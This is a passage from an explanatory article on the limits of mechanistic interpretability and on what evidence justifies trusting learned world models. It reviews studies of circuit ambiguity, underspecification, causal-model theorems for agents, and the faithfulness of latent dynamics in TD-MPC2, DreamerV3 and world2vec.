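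To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests correctly detected two mechanisms. However, circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable analysis choices and obtains circuits that differ in function as well as structure.

The kind of intervention also matters, because setting neurons to zero can show that a model needs them without showing what information they carry. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations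 were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons' signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city.

Yavuz then gave three models questions with an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step alone, which usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the answer. Sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was true for three of the ten questions where the whole group changed the answer in one model, seven of ten in another and seven of eight in the third.

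### Which explanations can researchers rule out?

One response is to restrict the alignment maps, for example to linear ones. A linear map cannot act as a lookup table, so this restriction removes the most extreme false alignments. But Méloux and colleagues used a stricter limit, requiring each variable to occupy whole neurons, and still found 159 placements. Choosing a restriction also requires an assumption about how networks store information, which is part of what researchers want to discover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in attempts to split activations into features, since more than one set of features can describe the same activity.

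In the second XOR network, preferring simpler explanations eliminates the two formulas with a redundant step and leaves one algorithm, written in two ways. But two neurons in the first layer can each serve as A OR B, and changing either one alone can change the output, so an account that mentions only one of them is simpler but leaves out part of the mechanism. Choosing the smallest circuit also does not settle how to interpret it, as the circuit with 24 interpretations shows.

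The smallest circuit may not describe the whole model well either. Chen and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 with only three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. Removing any one of these connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

New interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit all the existing data. In the second XOR network, one could set the two first-layer neurons to the combination that never occurs naturally. The later neuron's activation should then be above the boundary if it computes the OR of the two, and below it if it copies the first neuron. Testing on new cases also showed that the alignments of Sutter and colleagues were artificial, because a nonlinear map trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another.

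XOR has only four inputs, so there are no new cases of that kind to try. The four formulas that passed the interchange test already agree with the network on every swap of their own variables. Telling them apart would require other interventions, such as changing two neurons at once or inserting values that no input produces. Results from artificial states may mislead, however, because such states may activate pathways that the network does not normally use.

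Some explanations are compatible because they describe the same computation at different levels, as with the Clock and Pizza solutions to modular addition. Similarly, it is correct to say that the XOR network with units u and v compares the number of 1s with one and with two, and also that it computes OR and AND. But if one account has a neuron separating 11 from the other inputs and another has the same neuron already holding the XOR, the two are compatible only as partial descriptions of an activation with more than two values.

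Researchers also have to fix the level of description before comparing two networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if researchers may choose any level at which two networks match, sharing an interpretation only means having the same outputs. For instance, all networks that compute XOR correctly have the same interpretation at the level of "computes XOR".

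Finally, an explanation may only need to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, any of the 45,543 interpretations is enough to predict the XOR network's output, although a table with four rows would work just as well. The choice matters for predicting what happens when a particular neuron fails, because an interpretation of a circuit that leaves out the neuron doesn't show the effect of its failure, even if the circuit has zero error.

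## What evidence would justify trusting a learned world model?

People have to decide whether to rely on a learned model, for example to plan a robot's movements, even when nobody knows exactly how it works. The evidence they need depends on how much the intended use differs from the training data.

### Why a larger test set does not help

A test set drawn from the training distribution cannot distinguish models that agree on every input the distribution can produce. If the models disagree only on rare inputs, the test set must include some of those inputs to reveal the difference. For the parity network that is wrong only when 80 or more of 100 fair coin flips are 1s, a test set of a million sequences has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including such a case. If the tester instead makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.8, the network will get more than half of the sequences wrong.

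An ordinary test set provides a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source. After 30,000 random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

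dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D.

Here S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person remains infectious. Early on, S is almost equal to N, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.6 per day with D = 2.5 days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 6% in the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would show which forecast to believe.

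The same study trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of those images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. A larger model pretrained on far more images was much more accurate on altered images, but its accuracy still varied more between runs on altered images than on ordinary ones.

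However, retrained models can agree and still be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the doctors' judgement, so even the best possible predictor for those data would use them, and retraining with a different seed would not remove the problem.

### Competence under many changes

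Some theorems about agents (systems that choose actions to achieve goals) start from a stronger premise than a low loss and reach a stronger conclusion.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score. The agent's regret is the difference between the best achievable expected score and its own expected score. Local interventions can change the environment by altering a variable in a way that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value or swapping 0 and 1. The agent is told about the change but is not trained further.

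Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, its decisions determine the causal model of the environment. This model specifies which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. They prove this by finding mixtures at which the best decision changes.

For example, suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing a bit Y that it cannot see. With probability 1 − p we set another bit, X, to 1, and with probability p we set Y to 0. Let q be the probability that Y is 1 after we set X to 1. Guessing 1 is better when (1 − p)q is above 1/2. If the agent switches its guess at p = 3/8, q must be 0.8. Repeating the procedure with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y.

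If the regret is small but not zero, the error in the recovered probabilities is roughly proportional to it, and weak causal links may be missed. The theorem also makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would extend to cases where it does.
- Some change in the environment alters the best decision.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a relevant variable never affects the expected score.
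- The agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe.

The last assumption is very demanding, and ordinary test data cannot show whether an agent meets it. Training data that fit both causal directions, as with the two correlated normal variables discussed earlier, do not contain enough information to guarantee such robustness. The theorem also applies only to variables that influence the score.

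### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal instead of the environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current one, and every state can be reached from every other. The probability P that a given action in one state leads to another stays fixed over time. A world model here is an estimate of P.

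A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent's choices can reveal P, the probability that pressing a button lights a lamp, if we offer it two ways to succeed. It can step left and then press the button 100 times, succeeding if the lamp lights at most k times. Or it can step right and then do the same, succeeding if the lamp lights more than k times. If P is 0.3, the better first step is right when k is 29 and left when k is 30. We can therefore estimate P from the value of k at which a competent agent switches from right to left, even if it never presses the button.

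For a deterministic agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the bound is 0.105. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 5,500 subgoals. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound for n = 51 is 0.0067, more than six times P, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

The result also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on goals that must be achieved immediately after its first action, even if its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

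They tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as n, the length of the goals the agents could handle, increased.

The general method applies the same procedure to every agent and environment and uses only the agent's choices as input. Unlike a flexible alignment map between a network and an algorithm, it therefore cannot supply the answer itself. But the theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem also does not settle the causal direction between two variables in the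 same state.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, objects that two of the assumptions weaken the result, because real environments are often only partly visible and many agents choose actions at random. The paper extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, as the lamp example shows. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between left and right succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices contain no information about P. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

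Both papers by Richens and his coauthors improve on the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. They point out that the older theorem shows much less, since the controller it describes could take the same action in every state.

### When a planner does not need its predictions

These theorems require success across a large class of tasks. Success at one task is much weaker evidence, as an experiment with a simulated robot arm shows. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) combined pretrained video encoders with a small network that predicted how each action would change the encoder's output. A planner then searched for actions whose predicted results matched images from an expert's demonstration.

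To find out whether the learned predictions mattered, the researchers replaced the trained predictor with one that had random weights and kept everything else the same:

| Encoder | Images | Task | Successes, trained | Successes, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Clear | Close a door | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Clear | Open a drawer | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Simulated snow | Close a door | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
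| VideoMAEv2 | Clear | Open a drawer | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Clear | Close a door | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With V-JEPA 2 and clear images, the planner could close the door without useful predictions, apparently by greedily matching the demonstration images. In the other cases, the planner depended on what the predictor had learned. Without the untrained control, 28 successes out of 30 would have looked like equally good evidence for trusting the predictor in both door experiments.

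The planner also opened a window, a task absent from the predictor's training, in 34 of 40 attempts with V-JEPA 2 and 35 of 40 with V-JEPA 2.1. This suggests that the learned dynamics transfer, but the untrained control was not tested on this task. The expert's images also helped the planner more than a single picture of the goal would have.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares a learned model with a perfect simulator on 16 robot-arm tasks. It finds that a world model can guide planning only when the target lies close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

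### High rewards with inaccurate dynamics

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests learned dynamics more directly. It calls a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding the new observation. Second, different physical states must have different latent states. The second condition is necessary because a model that encoded every observation as zero would predict its own latent states perfectly.

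They measured the first condition with a score they call latent rollout consistency, which is the R² between the latent states the model predicts when rolled forward without new observations and those encoded from the actual observations. They tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn partly from rewards, and LeWM, which learns only to predict. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, moving a jointed arm to a target (Reacher) and balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole).

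On CartPole, TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% for consistency ten steps ahead when it received the true positions and velocities, but only 29.6% when it learned from camera images. It still earned high rewards from images because it also had components trained to estimate rewards and choose actions. When the researchers planned with the learned dynamics alone, without these components, rewards fell sharply on the pendulum and CartPole. Models with accurate dynamics did about as well as before.

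The problem arose partly because the image-based models estimated velocities poorly. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities at the start raised its ten-step consistency on CartPole to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward did not correlate significantly with consistency 30 steps ahead.

Linear probes may not detect bad dynamics either. In one control experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true physical state as the latent state and added noise only to the transitions. The state remained perfectly readable, but the planner's reward fell as the noise increased. They present their results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic tasks and do not claim that all latent world models fail this way.

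### Recovery or memorisation?

A model could also predict well by copying what happened after similar states in its training data. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with 35 TD-MPC2 models trained on a pendulum, using five random seeds for each of seven settings. They scored each predicted path on a scale where 1 was a perfect match, 0 was as accurate as predicting that the pendulum would not move, and negative scores were worse. They compared the models with simple predictors, including one that looked up the most similar recorded state.

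At ten steps, the models with default settings scored 0.58 on average, while the best alternative scored 0.28. The trained models were significantly better in six of the seven settings at ten steps, in two at five steps, and in none at 25 steps. At 25 steps the memorising alternatives scored below zero, so the strongest alternative was a prediction of no movement.

The researchers then altered the models' latent states and compared the effects with those of the corresponding changes in a real simulator. Predicting no effect would give an error of 1, but the models' average error ranged from 1.29 to 1.61 at ten steps and from 1.73 to 2.27 at 25 steps. The models had learned more than a lookup table, but they did not respond to interventions as the pendulum would. However, the researchers used a linear map (plus a constant) to translate latent states into observations and changed only selected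 directions in the latent space, so they may have missed dynamics that the models stored in another form.

### Training for faithful dynamics

*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to train models whose dynamics are faithful from the start. The method uses no rewards. It encodes three successive images as a latent state and learns how fast that state changes under each action. During training, it predicts many steps ahead and compares each predicted state with the encoding of what actually happened. An additional loss term prevents the model from giving every observation the same encoding.

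The researchers compared the better of two versions with the three earlier systems, all using camera images. Consistency is the average over the three tasks for predictions one second ahead, and rewards are out of 1,000:

| System | Consistency | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
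| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

On the pendulum and Reacher, world2vec was accurate and controlled both systems well, with far fewer parameters than the other models. Predicting many steps ahead during training was important. In the other version of world2vec, increasing the training horizon from one step to 20 raised one-second consistency on CartPole from zero to 86.4%.

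But world2vec did not solve CartPole from images, while the two systems with much less accurate dynamics did. A model can also have good consistency when its latent states are missing information. In that other version, one CartPole model had a consistency of 88.9%, but a network trained to predict the physical state from its latent states reached an R² of only 0.39.

Schmidt and colleagues also applied world2vec to 71 chaotic systems, this time limiting the learned dynamics to sums of simple polynomial terms so that people could read them as equations. Random disturbances in the systems made the hidden states easier to recover. The median R² between the true states and their best linear reconstruction rose from about 0.7 with no disturbances to 0.97 with the strongest. This result agrees with identifiability theory, in which more varied data can rule out more alternatives.

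The researchers display the recovered equations for one system. They chose it from the ten with the best predictions because separate training runs agreed on it most closely. They also needed the true states to convert the learned equations into the original coordinates. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover known equations, but someone studying an unknown system could not check the result in the same way.

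### Choosing a test for the intended use

Recovering the true mechanism is unnecessary if a model will only make predictions on data like its training data and its average error is acceptable. For example, a forecaster who only observes the output of the machine with states L and R would not predict it any better by distinguishing that machine from the equivalent one with states L′ and R′. Accurate dynamics may also be unnecessary for a controller with one fixed task. TD-MPC2 balances the pole despite its poor long-range predictions, and a user who only needs a balanced pole can test that directly.

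But using a model can change the distribution. If doctors consult the skin cancer network before they examine a lesion, there will be no ink marks for it to use. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a day.

For uses that go beyond the training data, the right test depends on which alternative explanation would cause harm if it were true. Each test below can provide evidence against one explanation of a model's success, but leaves others open:

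| Test | Explanation that a good result counts against | Explanation that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted inputs, such as pixelated pictures | The model relies on a regularity that the shift removes | It relies on another regularity that survives the shift |
| Interventions, such as pushing a pendulum | The model has learned only how variables vary together when nobody interferes | It has learned a different law that gives the same response to the interventions tried |
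| New tasks, including forced detours and the inductive bias probe | The model has learned only what its original task required | The new task has its own shortcut, or the model learned what it needed during retraining |
| Rare intermediate values, such as unusually high counts in a parity task | The model is right only for common values | It uses another intermediate quantity whose rare values the test did not reach |
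| Replacing the learned dynamics with untrained ones (a good result is that performance falls) | The planner succeeds without the learned dynamics | The dynamics are good enough for this task but wrong elsewhere |
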